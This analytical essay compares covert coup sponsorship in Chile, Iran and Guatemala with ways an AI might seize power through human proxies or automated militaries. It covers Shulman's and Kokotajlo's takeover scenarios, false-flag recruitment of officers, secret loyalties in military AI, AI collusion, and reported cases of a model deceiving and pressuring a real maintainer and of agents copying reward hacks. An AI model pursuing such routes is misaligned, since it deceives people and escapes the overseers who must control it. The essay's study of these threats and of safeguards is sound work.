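Salvador Allende, a socialist, won the most votes in Chile's presidential election on 4 September 1970. He had no absolute majority, so the Chilean Congress had to confirm him in a vote due on 24 October. On 15 September President Nixon told the CIA to stop him. Gregory Treverton, who worked for the Senate committee that investigated the agency in 1975, read out the notes that CIA director Richard Helms had made at the meeting. Helms put the odds of success at perhaps one in ten and the available money at $10 million or more. The plan, which insiders called Track II, bypassed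 the ambassador and the State and Defense Departments, which kept it secret but also excluded the officials most likely to object.

The main obstacle was the army's commander, General René Schneider, who held that the constitution obliged the army to let Allende take office. The CIA was in touch with three groups of plotters, and all of them said that a coup would require kidnapping Schneider. Two attempts, on 19 and 20 October, failed. On 22 October a group linked to a retired general, Roberto Viaux, stopped Schneider's car and shot him when he resisted. He died three days later. The killing shocked the officer corps into uniting behind the constitution, and Congress confirmed Allende on schedule.

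The plot in Chile had much in common with the one in Iran. The plotters included the general in command of the Santiago garrison, and the sponsor had far more money than it could use. But nobody with more authority over the army than Schneider would give the order. In Iran the Shah could overrule the chief of staff, whereas Chile's outgoing president, Eduardo Frei, refused to take part. The army overthrew Allende in 1973, after its own leaders decided to.

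### How often sponsorship works

The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989 for her book *Covert Regime Change*. More than 60% of them failed and most did not stay secret, according to a 2019 review in War on the Rocks. Backing a coup worked far more often than supporting militant groups. In a 2016 Washington Post article, which used a slightly larger count, O'Rourke reported that nine of the 14 coups the United States backed put its chosen leaders in power, while only five of its 36 attempts to topple a government through militant groups succeeded.

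Sponsors who worked through insiders thus did about as well as coup plotters in general, who succeed about half the time. Fourteen cases are too few to show that American help improved the odds. Sponsors also tend to back a coup when local officers already seem ready to act, so some of the nine successful coups might have succeeded without American help. The figures may also leave out operations that nobody has discovered.

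*Catastrophic Success* (Downes, 2023) examined about 120 cases over two centuries in which one state overthrew another's government, openly or covertly. Downes found that the target country became more likely to have a civil war, and its new leader more likely to lose power violently. The risk of conflict between the two states did not fall. According to a note from the Oslo peace institute PRIO, Downes separates cases in which the intervener replaced only the leader from those in which it also built new institutions or restored an earlier regime. Replacing only the leader was particularly likely to end badly, especially if the army fell apart.

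These results do not prove that intervention caused all the trouble, because interveners often choose countries that are already unstable. A critic in Boston Review objects that Downes would also have to show that leaving the old regime in place would have been better. That objection matters much less for whether a sponsor can expect to control what it has started than for whether a government should intervene.

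Adam Casey studies sponsors who support a dictator already in office. In a blurb on the Hachette Speakers Bureau site, the political scientist Steven Levitsky describes Casey's book as a study of 280 Cold War autocracies in which US-backed regimes were far less stable than Soviet-backed ones. Casey explains the difference, as he does in *The Durability of Client Regimes*, by how each patron treated its client's army. Soviet advisers helped to place party officials and informers throughout the ranks. American advisers built armies that were more capable, more independent of the ruler and able to remove him. In Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024), the host summarises the argument as Western military aid creating the conditions for coups.

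### Proxies with their own aims

A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts for you has different aims and you cannot fully watch them. A sponsor faces this problem even before the coup. In the early hours of 20 October 1970, the commander of the Santiago garrison went to the American army attaché to collect $50,000 for Schneider's abductors. According to *Track II* (1970), a CIA report written the next day, the attaché refused to pay until he had proof of the kidnapping, and later learned that it had not happened. Paying only on proof protects a sponsor from being cheated, but it does not stop proxies from acting against the sponsor's wishes. The CIA had told Viaux days earlier that his plot was premature, and his group went ahead anyway. The Senate staff report *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973*, republished by the Transnational Institute, adds that the CIA gave three weapons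 to one group of officers, who returned them, and that a different group apparently carried out the fatal attack.

The local allies most eager for foreign help with a coup are often the weakest, because a general with a large following may not need it. In Iran in 1953, General Fazlollah Zahedi was willing to replace Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddegh with American and British backing, but when the first attempt failed he could only hide.

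Once in office, the proxy answers to his own army and public as well as to the sponsor. A review of Downes's book in Responsible Statecraft (2021) calls this the problem of competing principals. His own people may overthrow him for obeying the sponsor, and the sponsor may turn against him for doing what they want instead. Suppose that obeying the sponsor gives him a 40% chance of losing power to opponents at home, and that refusing cuts this to 10%. He will refuse unless doing so raises the chance that the sponsor removes him by more than 30 percentage points. Before the coup, the sponsor could ruin him just by withdrawing its help, but that threat is weaker once he has an army and a treasury.

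American officials doubted that they could install a leader in Iran who would both stay in power and do what they wanted. In late 1952 Walter Bedell Smith, then director of the CIA, told a British colleague that even if Mosaddeq were overthrown, "you will never get your own man to stick in his place". Two days after the 1953 coup, Henry Byroade, a senior State Department official, wrote that any effective Iranian leader had to follow nationalist aspirations or commit political suicide. The new prime minister, Zahedi, was therefore unlikely to reverse many of Mosaddeq's policies. He could not become a military dictator either, because the army was loyal to the Shah, who distrusted strong prime ministers. The Shah removed Zahedi in 1955. The United States still got much of what it wanted, including a quick oil settlement and a friendly government for 26 years, because the Shah feared the Soviet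 Union and wanted American support.

A sponsor can end up at war with its proxy when their interests diverge. Rwanda and Uganda helped Laurent Kabila take power in the Congo in 1997. Their troops made him look like a foreign puppet, so he ordered them out the next year, and both countries invaded. Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, used the Congo wars as a case study alongside a new dataset, and found that imposing a new regime damages relations between the two states more often than it improves them. Good Authority's *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran* explains that dictators installed from abroad are the most vulnerable to conflicting loyalties because they often have little support at home.

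### What exposure does

A plot can collapse if it is exposed before the coup, as the one in Iran nearly did after its first attempt was betrayed. In Chile, according to the CIA's report of 21 October, officers at the station worried that a man whose arrest was front-page news might name others involved.

The proxy risks his colleagues seeing him as a traitor instead of a rival. The promise of a safe life abroad had made the soldier willing to join at a 43% chance of success. If he learns that a foreign power is behind the plot, and the value he puts on loyalty rises from 1 to 4, he will need an 86% chance.

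In Guatemala, though, the sponsor's visibility helped the coup. Arbenz's government had published evidence of the plot in January 1954, and his officers would not fight Castillo Armas because they had little doubt about who was backing him. Knowing who the sponsor is discourages people who resent it, but can also persuade those who fear it to give way, provided the sponsor has the power they fear.

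Exposure may harm the sponsor much later. Koch writes that most Iranians were convinced of the CIA's role despite decades of official denials, and revolutionaries in 1979 used it against the Shah and the United States. The agency formally acknowledged its part only in 2013, as *CIA documents acknowledge its role in Iran's 1953 coup* recounts. Chile's plotters failed, but the Senate still exposed their sponsor five years later. The United States, however, was a superpower and could withstand the damage.

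### When sponsorship worked

Comparing the successes in Iran and Guatemala with the failure in Chile and the later careers of imposed leaders suggests six conditions. Because they come from only a few cases, they are better treated as questions to ask about any would-be sponsor than as laws.

1. **Insiders already want the leader gone.** There must be people with rank, near the centre of power, who would gain from his fall even if the sponsor did not exist.
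2. **Someone with local authority can release the army from its orders.** When a soldier asks who has commanded this, he must get an answer that he accepts. The Shah could supply one in Iran, and the front-line commanders did so in Guatemala. In Chile nobody would.
3. **The sponsor adds something that changes what insiders expect.** In Iran this was mainly persistence and in Guatemala the threat of invasion. If the insiders would have acted at the same time without the sponsor, the case says nothing about its power.
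4. **The people who matter either do not know about the sponsor or fear it more than they resent it.** The test is what undecided officers would do if they learned the truth on the morning of the coup.
5. **The proxy's own interests will keep him useful afterwards.** A sponsor should assume that he will do what helps him survive. It succeeds to the extent that this is also what it wants, as it partly was with the Shah and was not with Kabila.
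6. **The sponsor can afford to fail.** Most covert operations in O'Rourke's data failed, and most became known. The United States could deny its part, absorb the embarrassment and try again elsewhere. A sponsor that would not survive discovery would be taking a much greater risk with each attempt.

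## Whether an AI could work through humans in the same way

A foreign sponsor doesn't need the target country to accept it, because its local allies have the rank and legitimacy it lacks. An AI that nobody would accept as a ruler might use people in the same way. Like the CIA in Iran, it would need insiders who already wanted the leader gone and someone the army would obey. Such people exist in many countries. The AI would have to find them, offer them something they wanted, keep them useful afterwards, and survive if its role were discovered.

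### Shulman's argument

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, that an AI could do much of this. His scenario begins with AIs that have secretly taken control of the servers they run on. People could still destroy those servers, so the AIs need either physical power or human protection.

AIs could start by stealing money, as North Korea does, and using it to hire people "under false appearances", including criminals. The money would pay for covert, illegal jobs that need humans to carry them out, though Shulman does not think it would pay for a national army.

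The AIs could also bargain with governments. A country that is behind in AI has reason to fear those ahead, and an escaped AI could offer to help it catch up. In return, the AI would ask for workers, and for server farms and robots under its own control. Shulman mentions North Korea, China and Russia as possible customers. The AI could begin with technology whose benefits the government could check at once, and warn that another country might take the deal instead.

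Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, and hoped that even China or Russia would refuse. He then suggested that the AI could get around such a refusal by pretending to be a criminal gang that needed servers and could not rent them openly.

Shulman replied that one might hope so, but he thought the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say that it was not hostile, that it had never agreed to obey human officials, and that it would give up little by treating its helpers well. It might negotiate better than any human politician and know its counterparts' secrets. It could also combine its offers with threats. Above all, a government that refused could not be sure that other governments would refuse too.

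Even a sensible government could find that last point persuasive. Suppose the AI needs only one government's help to take over, every country would lose 20 units in a takeover, and any country that accepts the deal would gain 2. Let r be the chance that some other government accepts. A government then loses 20r on average if it refuses and 18 if it accepts, so accepting is better when r is above 0.9. A government that has ten rivals, and thinks each has a 25% chance of accepting, would put r at about 0.94. It would accept, although all the countries would be better off if they all refused.

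A government could also report the offer, which the example leaves out. If it told the others what the AI had asked for, they could look for the AI's servers and watch one another for signs of a deal. The AI would therefore want each government to believe that its rivals were about to accept, much as coup plotters tell each commander that the others have already joined. Governments that distrust one another might well believe this, and might not believe their rivals' denials. But if the AI needed several governments' help, a single refusal could stop it, and the argument that refusing is pointless would fail.

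### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Shulman also cited the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which a few hundred foreigners became the centre of a local rebellion. Daniel Kokotajlo had developed this parallel in a 2020 post for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI.

Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and for a while ruled the city through him. When the inhabitants rebelled, the Spaniards killed the emperor and fought their way out with heavy losses. They attacked again in May 1521 and won, with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 warriors from peoples who had turned against the Aztecs.

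Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532. He captured its emperor in an ambush, gave orders through him for months, killed him, and then ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and depended on local allies. By 1513 he had largely succeeded.

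Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly with only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning, even if the invaders know little about the region and are fighting one another. He argues that an AI would therefore not need godlike powers to take over. He imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

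The people of both empires had no reason to regard the Spaniards as their rightful rulers. The Spaniards secured obedience by giving orders through the captured emperors, and they got an army from their allies. The Shah and his officers gave the CIA the same two things in 1953.

The most common objection is that disease defeated the Aztecs and Incas. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso, that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled, and that it struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. His reply is weaker for Peru, where Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. If disease had killed nine out of ten Incas, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered Pizarro's 168 Spaniards, but an empire that loses so many people may also lose the officials and commanders who hold it together.

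A second objection is that the allies did most of the fighting. Spaniards were at most about one in 80 of the attackers in the final assault on Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo accepts this and counts the diplomacy that won the allies over as part of the conquerors' advantage. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and training could have taken Mexico. That may be right, but Cortés's allies had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. The case is therefore much better evidence that an outsider can direct an existing conflict than that an outsider can create one.

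Critics can also say that Kokotajlo chose unusual successes. He answers that three such conquerors from one corner of Europe in one short period can hardly be a coincidence, and that he found Afonso only after predicting a third case would exist. This is a fair defence against the charge of cherry-picking. However, the three expeditions shared much of their equipment and experience, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Kokotajlo also says they prove nothing about AI.

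The conquests were also much slower than a coup. Cortés took two years, Afonso took about seven, and the Spaniards did not secure Peru until 1572. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and subjugated their allies, who had not known how such alliances usually end. A government that received an offer from an AI could read about what happened to the allies of Cortés. A desperate government might accept anyway, but that knowledge makes it harder for an AI to recruit allies in the same way.

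### How well AI persuades people

An AI sponsor would have to recruit people by talking to them, mostly in writing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. The most advanced models moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point to its persuasive effect.

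In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models competed with several groups of people across 18,978 conversations. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had three weeks' notice and could earn cash bonuses. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. AI also raised over three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

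AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Listeners were bad at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones.

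In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI that persuaded an officer months before a coup might therefore have to keep talking to him until it began.

Officers would also have to act, and persuading people to act works differently from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 people talked to an AI about a real petition or, for comparison, about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The increase came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who did not.

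If this pattern held for coups, an AI would be better at getting a disgruntled colonel to act than at turning a loyal one. Successful sponsors have likewise worked with officers who were already disgruntled. But signing a petition is legal and takes a minute, whereas joining a coup can get an officer killed. The participants were also paid and had agreed to the conversation, while an officer who received a long political message from a stranger might delete it.

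An AI could make up for a low success rate by approaching many more people than human agents could, but any of them might report it. Suppose 5% of the officers it contacts agree to help and 2% report it. After contacting 50 officers, it can expect two or three recruits, but the chance that nobody has reported it is only 36%. The AI might survive some reports, because officials who receive fraudulent messages every week may dismiss its message as another fraud. It could also sound people out with vague questions first, as human plotters do.

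### A model that pressured a real person

In July 2026 an AI model tried to deceive and pressure real people although nobody had told it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked several models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of this test. In ten of them, AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) by Anthropic, the model's developer.

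UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to the institute's earlier report, the model had also researched the project's maintainers, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the model telling the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the smaller model Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning appeared at one point to refuse to continue, stating that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering.

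The fake accounts were a small version of the coup plotters' bluff, meant to convince one person with authority that others had already made up their minds. The maintainer still refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The model was trying to solve its task, and there is no sign that it wanted power. The institute had deliberately given it internet access and turned off the developer's filters against hacking, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. The model may also have thought that the people were part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often came to believe this for invalid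 reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

So the incident is good evidence that a model can invent this kind of social pressure by itself, but only weak evidence of how well it works. An army officer would be a harder target than a software maintainer in some ways, because he can ask his colleagues in person what they think, but he may be less used to suspecting strangers' online accounts.

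### Helpers who know and helpers who do not

People have done small jobs for AI without knowing it. In a safety test before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the model, with some help from researchers, got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had poor eyesight. Companies have since begun selling agents that can send email and make purchases for their users, so an AI now needs less help to hire someone.

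An unknowing helper of this kind is cheap to hire and can tell the police little. An AI could divide a large job among many such people so that none of them saw its purpose. But this works only for tasks that look innocent, such as delivering a parcel for an unknown client, so it would not get a garrison commander to move his troops.

A knowing helper understands that he is serving an AI with its own goals. He could take risks, lie and hold office for it. He might do so for money, from fear, because he thinks AIs would govern better, or because he is fond of a particular model. Some users already feel such fondness. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company soon restored it for paying customers. It withdrew the model again in February 2026 despite further protests.

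Those users wanted to keep a product they liked, and almost none of them would have helped it seize a country. But a popular model has so many users that even one devoted follower in a million could amount to hundreds of people. Few of them would command troops, and one garrison commander would be more useful in a coup than all the rest. The AI could not choose who became attached to it.

Between these two groups are people who know they are joining a plot but are wrong about who is behind it. Intelligence services have long recruited agents "under a false flag", letting them believe they are working for a different country. An AI could tell a colonel that it was an officer of a friendly government, or let him think it was a tool belonging to a rich exile. This is a more serious version of Patel's suggestion about the gang. The AI would gain helpers who had real authority and had accepted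 the risks of a coup, but who would not have to accept an AI as their master.

Their loyalty would depend on the deception. The colonel would expect to meet someone eventually, or to see a sign that the friendly government was involved, such as an ambassador's hint or a visa for his family. An AI could hire an actor or forge a document, but the colonel might check with the embassy. If he learned the truth, he might keep going because he had already committed a crime, or he might report the plot to try to save himself.

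### An AI and a foreign government as sponsors

Lack of money would rarely stop an AI from organizing a coup through humans. In Chile in 1970, the CIA had more money than it could use, but it failed to bring about a coup because no one with enough authority over the army would cooperate. An AI would still need that cooperation, even if it stole ten times as much money.

Knowledge about individual officers could help it more. An AI with access to a government's email might know which officers were bitter, in debt or already complaining to each other. In the persuasion experiments, personal information barely improved the AI's arguments, but here it would help the AI choose whom to approach. Suppose it contacted only officers who each had a 25% chance of agreeing and a 1% chance of reporting it. It would need just ten approaches to find two or three recruits, and the chance that nobody reported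 it would be 90%, compared with 36% when it approached officers less selectively.

The comparison is mixed on secrecy. An AI has no embassy staff who might talk to journalists, but it runs on computers that somebody owns and can monitor. AISI's security team discovered the July incident because it noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

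The American government survived the exposure of its coup plots and could try again in another country. An AI still under its developer's control might get only one attempt, because the developer could shut down or retrain every copy. Failure would be less damaging to the AI if copies had escaped to other computers. But many governments would search for those copies once they learned of them, whereas few governments ever tried to punish the United States for a failed coup.

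An AI would also find it hard to punish a proxy who betrayed it. Guatemala's officers gave way in 1954 because they thought American troops might come. An AI without forces of its own could stop paying a disloyal general or publish his secrets, though publishing them might also expose the plot. Shulman answers that an AI could threaten to kill leaders or large numbers of people. An AI able to do that would rely less on its allies and more on its weapons.

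Rewards raise a similar problem. A government can promise an officer asylum and a pension, and he can ask earlier exiles whether it kept its word. An AI cannot grant asylum and has no record of keeping such promises. But it can pay in advance, or supply technology that its client can test, as Shulman suggests. The two sides could also trade in small instalments, so that neither risked much at a time. A country might supply one building full of servers, receive a weapon design, and then decide whether to continue.

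Trading in instalments works only while each side still wants something from the other. Once the country hands over the last thing the AI needs, such as a factory that can build more factories, the AI has no reason to keep its side of the deal. A careful government would stop before that point, but it might not recognise it, especially if its engineers relied on the AI to explain what the factory could do.

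After a successful coup, the AI would face the principal-agent problem of human sponsors, whose proxies often stopped obeying once they had an army and a treasury. Manco Inca escaped from the Spaniards and led a rebellion against them. A president whom an AI had helped into office could likewise order his engineers to disconnect it.

An AI might have an advantage that the CIA lacked, because a new president might depend on it every day to draft his orders, watch his rivals and manage his budget, whereas Zahedi did not need American officers to run his ministries. The president would then lose much of his power if he disconnected the AI. The nearest human precedent is the Soviet practice of placing advisers and informers throughout a client's army, and Soviet clients did tend to last longer than American ones. The strength of the AI's hold would depend on whether the president could get the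 same services elsewhere. If he could buy another company's AI and have it running within a week, he would be about as free to turn on his sponsor as Manco Inca was to turn on the Spanish.

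## When AI systems replace the soldiers and officials

A president who depends on an AI for advice still governs through soldiers and officials, who can refuse to serve whoever is behind that advice. They would lose this power if AI systems replaced them. An AI would then have little need to persuade or deceive the state's staff, because most of them would be AI systems.

### The Forethought argument

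Hume observed that every ruler needs some people's willing obedience. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson and colleagues) bases its argument on this limit to rulers' power. Soldiers in established democracies rarely even attempt a coup, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

Sufficiently advanced AI could remove a coup leader's dependence on soldiers and officials. A robot soldier would refuse to clear a parliament only if someone had designed it to refuse. Officials sometimes delay or leak orders they think improper, but an AI doing their work might carry out the same orders. A strike like the one that defeated Kapp would achieve little if the gasworks were automated. The new ruler could eventually replace even the people who had helped him seize power with AI.

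The machines would have to obey one person, and Davidson and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A head of state could openly demand their obedience as commander-in-chief. On AXRP, Davidson says that a robot army loyal only to the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. Or the head of an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him and have it train its successors in the same way, until some of them controlled weapons. Someone with far better AI than everyone else might not need the machines' loyalty, because they could hack into military systems that others had deployed.

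Armies have obvious reasons to be careful about replacing soldiers with AI. Davidson and colleagues expect competition to override those reasons, because a country that automated slowly might fall behind its rivals, and officials could easily dismiss the danger of a coup as speculative. Military AI today only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. To prevent a coup, an autonomous weapon would sometimes have to disobey an officer who insisted that his order was legal, and few officers would want to take such a weapon into battle.

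The whole argument is about robots that can fully replace a soldier and AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy. Neither existed when the report came out in April 2025.

### One-tenth of the machines

The plotters would not need a fully automated army. A few battalions have been enough for past coups when other units did not intervene, and the same might be true of machines. Davidson's interviewer suggested that a coup would be hard to start if the AIs were as diverse as people. Davidson replied that it would be enough for 10% to be secretly loyal to the plotters if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

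Human soldiers often do nothing in a coup because they are unsure what other soldiers will do, whereas the machines would do nothing because their designers had told them to stay out of political disputes. Plotters would therefore not have to bluff the machines with a radio broadcast, but their success would depend on a design decision that someone else could change. Suppose that 10% of the machines are disloyal and that the larger active side wins. If the other machines all stand still, the plotters face no opposition. If one in eight of the others resists, the resisters make up about 11% of the force and outnumber the plotters' machines.

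Designers might therefore want the machines to defend the lawful government. But the machines would then need a way to decide which government was lawful, and anyone who could manipulate that decision might control most of the army. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest forbidding fully autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with a human uprising. This rule could itself produce the inactive 90%. But it would allow the weapons to fight other AI systems, so loyal machines could still stop disloyal ones if they could tell them apart.

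Suppose that machines provide 30% of a partly automated army's strength and that plotters control a third of those machines. The plotters then have a tenth of the army, and the other machines, a fifth of the army, do nothing. The remaining 70% are human soldiers, who will be guessing which side is going to win. The plotters' machines cannot lose their nerve or have second thoughts, but the plotters would still have to convince the human majority that the coup will succeed.

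### When the systems serve no human

In Davidson's example, the 10% are loyal to a person. Misaligned systems would be harder to create on purpose, and perhaps harder to get by accident. Someone who wants a secretly loyal AI can put a large research effort into teaching it to pass every test. A misaligned AI would have to hide its goals from tests without that training, and work out for itself when to act. Davidson therefore expects secret loyalties to become possible before this kind of scheming does.

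The systems would also have no leader to tell them when to start. Copies in different places would have to communicate without anyone noticing, or independently conclude that it was time to act. A copy that acted too early would alert the humans, much as the plotters' failed first attempt alerted Mosaddeq's government in Iran.

Some safeguards against human plotters would not work against misaligned AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing control of military AI among many officers, or requiring several of them to approve a major order. Either measure makes it harder for one general to stage a coup, but neither would stop machines that no longer obey any commander. Buying systems from several developers would help against both human plotters and misaligned AI. So would a remote off-switch, which Davidson and colleagues want engineers to hard-code so that it does not depend on the AI's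 own judgement.

In another branch of the scenario that Shulman described to Patel, the AIs that have secretly taken over their servers wait instead of looking for human allies, because people are pleased with their work and keep building factories and robots for them. One day a government gives an order to its largely automated military, and the military does not obey. By then the machines are far stronger than anything humans still control directly.

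Governments might build such an army because they distrust one another. Shulman thinks a country with a lead of a year or two could safely wait, since it could still build robots later if needed. When rivals are close behind, each country fears being helpless against the first to automate.

This would look more like Chile in 1973, where the armed forces as a whole turned on President Allende, than like Dahomey, where sixty soldiers acted and the rest of the army let them. But even in Chile the plotters had to push aside the navy's commander and arrest officers who were loyal to Allende. In Shulman's scenario no part of the automated army is loyal to the government, because he assumes that all the AIs in the world have already been subverted. That assumption explains why the military disobeys, but it is difficult to explain how so many systems could turn against people without any of them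 giving the others away.

### Would the AIs act together?

Finnveden, who co-wrote the Forethought report, has argued separately that AIs could form much larger conspiracies than people can. A human plot that needs thousands of members will probably include someone who reveals it. Human brains each develop separately, but a developer can run a huge number of copies of one model. The AIs inside a company would probably come from a few models with similar training, so they might share goals. Even if they did not, only a handful of parties would have to agree. The AIs would also write the company's code, run its security and train its next models, so a single misaligned model might be able to pass on its goals.

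A plot that relies on a few AI models could be more likely to stay secret than one that relies on many people, even if each model is more likely to expose it than each person. If each of 1,000 human plotters has a 1% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that it stays secret is about 1 in 23,000. If the plotters are instead five AI models, each with a 20% chance of exposing it, that chance is 33%.

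The calculation treats each model as a single plotter, but copies of a model do not all behave alike. They receive different instructions, read different documents and make some choices partly at random. If a million copies take part and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the plot, it is about as likely to stay secret as the plot with 1,000 people. Finnveden's argument therefore works only if the copies are extraordinarily consistent or only a few of them have to know about the plot. A leak would also have to reach someone who took it seriously, and an engineer might dismiss a real confession because models often produce strange text.

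### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can pick up bad behaviour from one another even when nobody has told them to cooperate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of which used the same OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it produced the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

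Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could look at their teammates' code and see whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

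Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others.

These results support part of Finnveden's argument. Copies of one model reacted in nearly the same way to the same cue, and agents that behaved well alone behaved badly in a group. A developer who tests agents one at a time could therefore miss this bad behavior, and an army that did the same might learn little about how thousands of its machines would behave together.

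But each agent was trying to pass its own test, and none depended on the others. They had no common plan, and their cheats were in code that anyone could read. Joint action against humans would require agents to pursue a shared goal for a long time, divide up the work and conceal it from people looking for it.

The habit of cheating was also easily broken. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for an agent that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second problem.

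### Rival models and informers

One model in Vaid's study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Models from different developers can therefore behave very differently in the same situation, though the ranking of developers may not be stable. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

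Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When agents saw one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Similarly, an AI that reported a plot might find it much easier to stop other AIs from joining if it did so before the plot appeared to be succeeding.

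Real armed forces would also be more varied than Vaid's networks. On AXRP, Davidson says he expects hundreds of AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than one model running identical robots. An AI that helped design these systems would have to make all of them secretly controllable while contractors' engineers or weaker AIs checked its work and the military looked for foreign sabotage. Davidson thinks this might be very hard. He also knows of no weapons manufacturer that has staged a coup with its own products. One reason is that several companies supply any large army, and they would have to collude.

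If a handful of companies were all running schemers, Finnveden thinks it more likely than not that those AIs could overcome this obstacle by agreeing to share power. As a first guess, their values might also be closer to one another's than to human values. This seems less certain than the argument about copies of one model. Two AIs that both want power may want it for incompatible purposes, and each would have to worry that the other would break the agreement once humans had lost power. The estimate also assumes that every leading company is running schemers. If one company's AI were honest, the others would have to hide the plot from it as well as from people.

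However, having several developers is not enough by itself. Suppose three companies each supply a third of an automated army, and one company's systems are misaligned. Those systems have more than three times the share that Davidson thought sufficient, so they could win if the other two-thirds did nothing. Splitting the army between developers would protect the government only if the other companies' systems could recognise what was happening and were allowed to resist, or if people could switch off the misaligned third in time.

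Honest AIs could also inform on the others. Shulman objects that one AI cannot be relied on to police another if both would welcome a takeover. Finnveden notes that people might not know which to believe if several AIs began accusing one another. This could be a serious problem with systems whose work no human understands. With less advanced systems, an informer could point to evidence such as an altered file or a hidden message, which is much easier for people to check than to find.

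### What armies and governments had automated by late 2026

The American war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, showed how quickly an army can come to rely on AI. Palantir's Maven Smart System analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that it supported almost all American strikes. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gave it long-term status.

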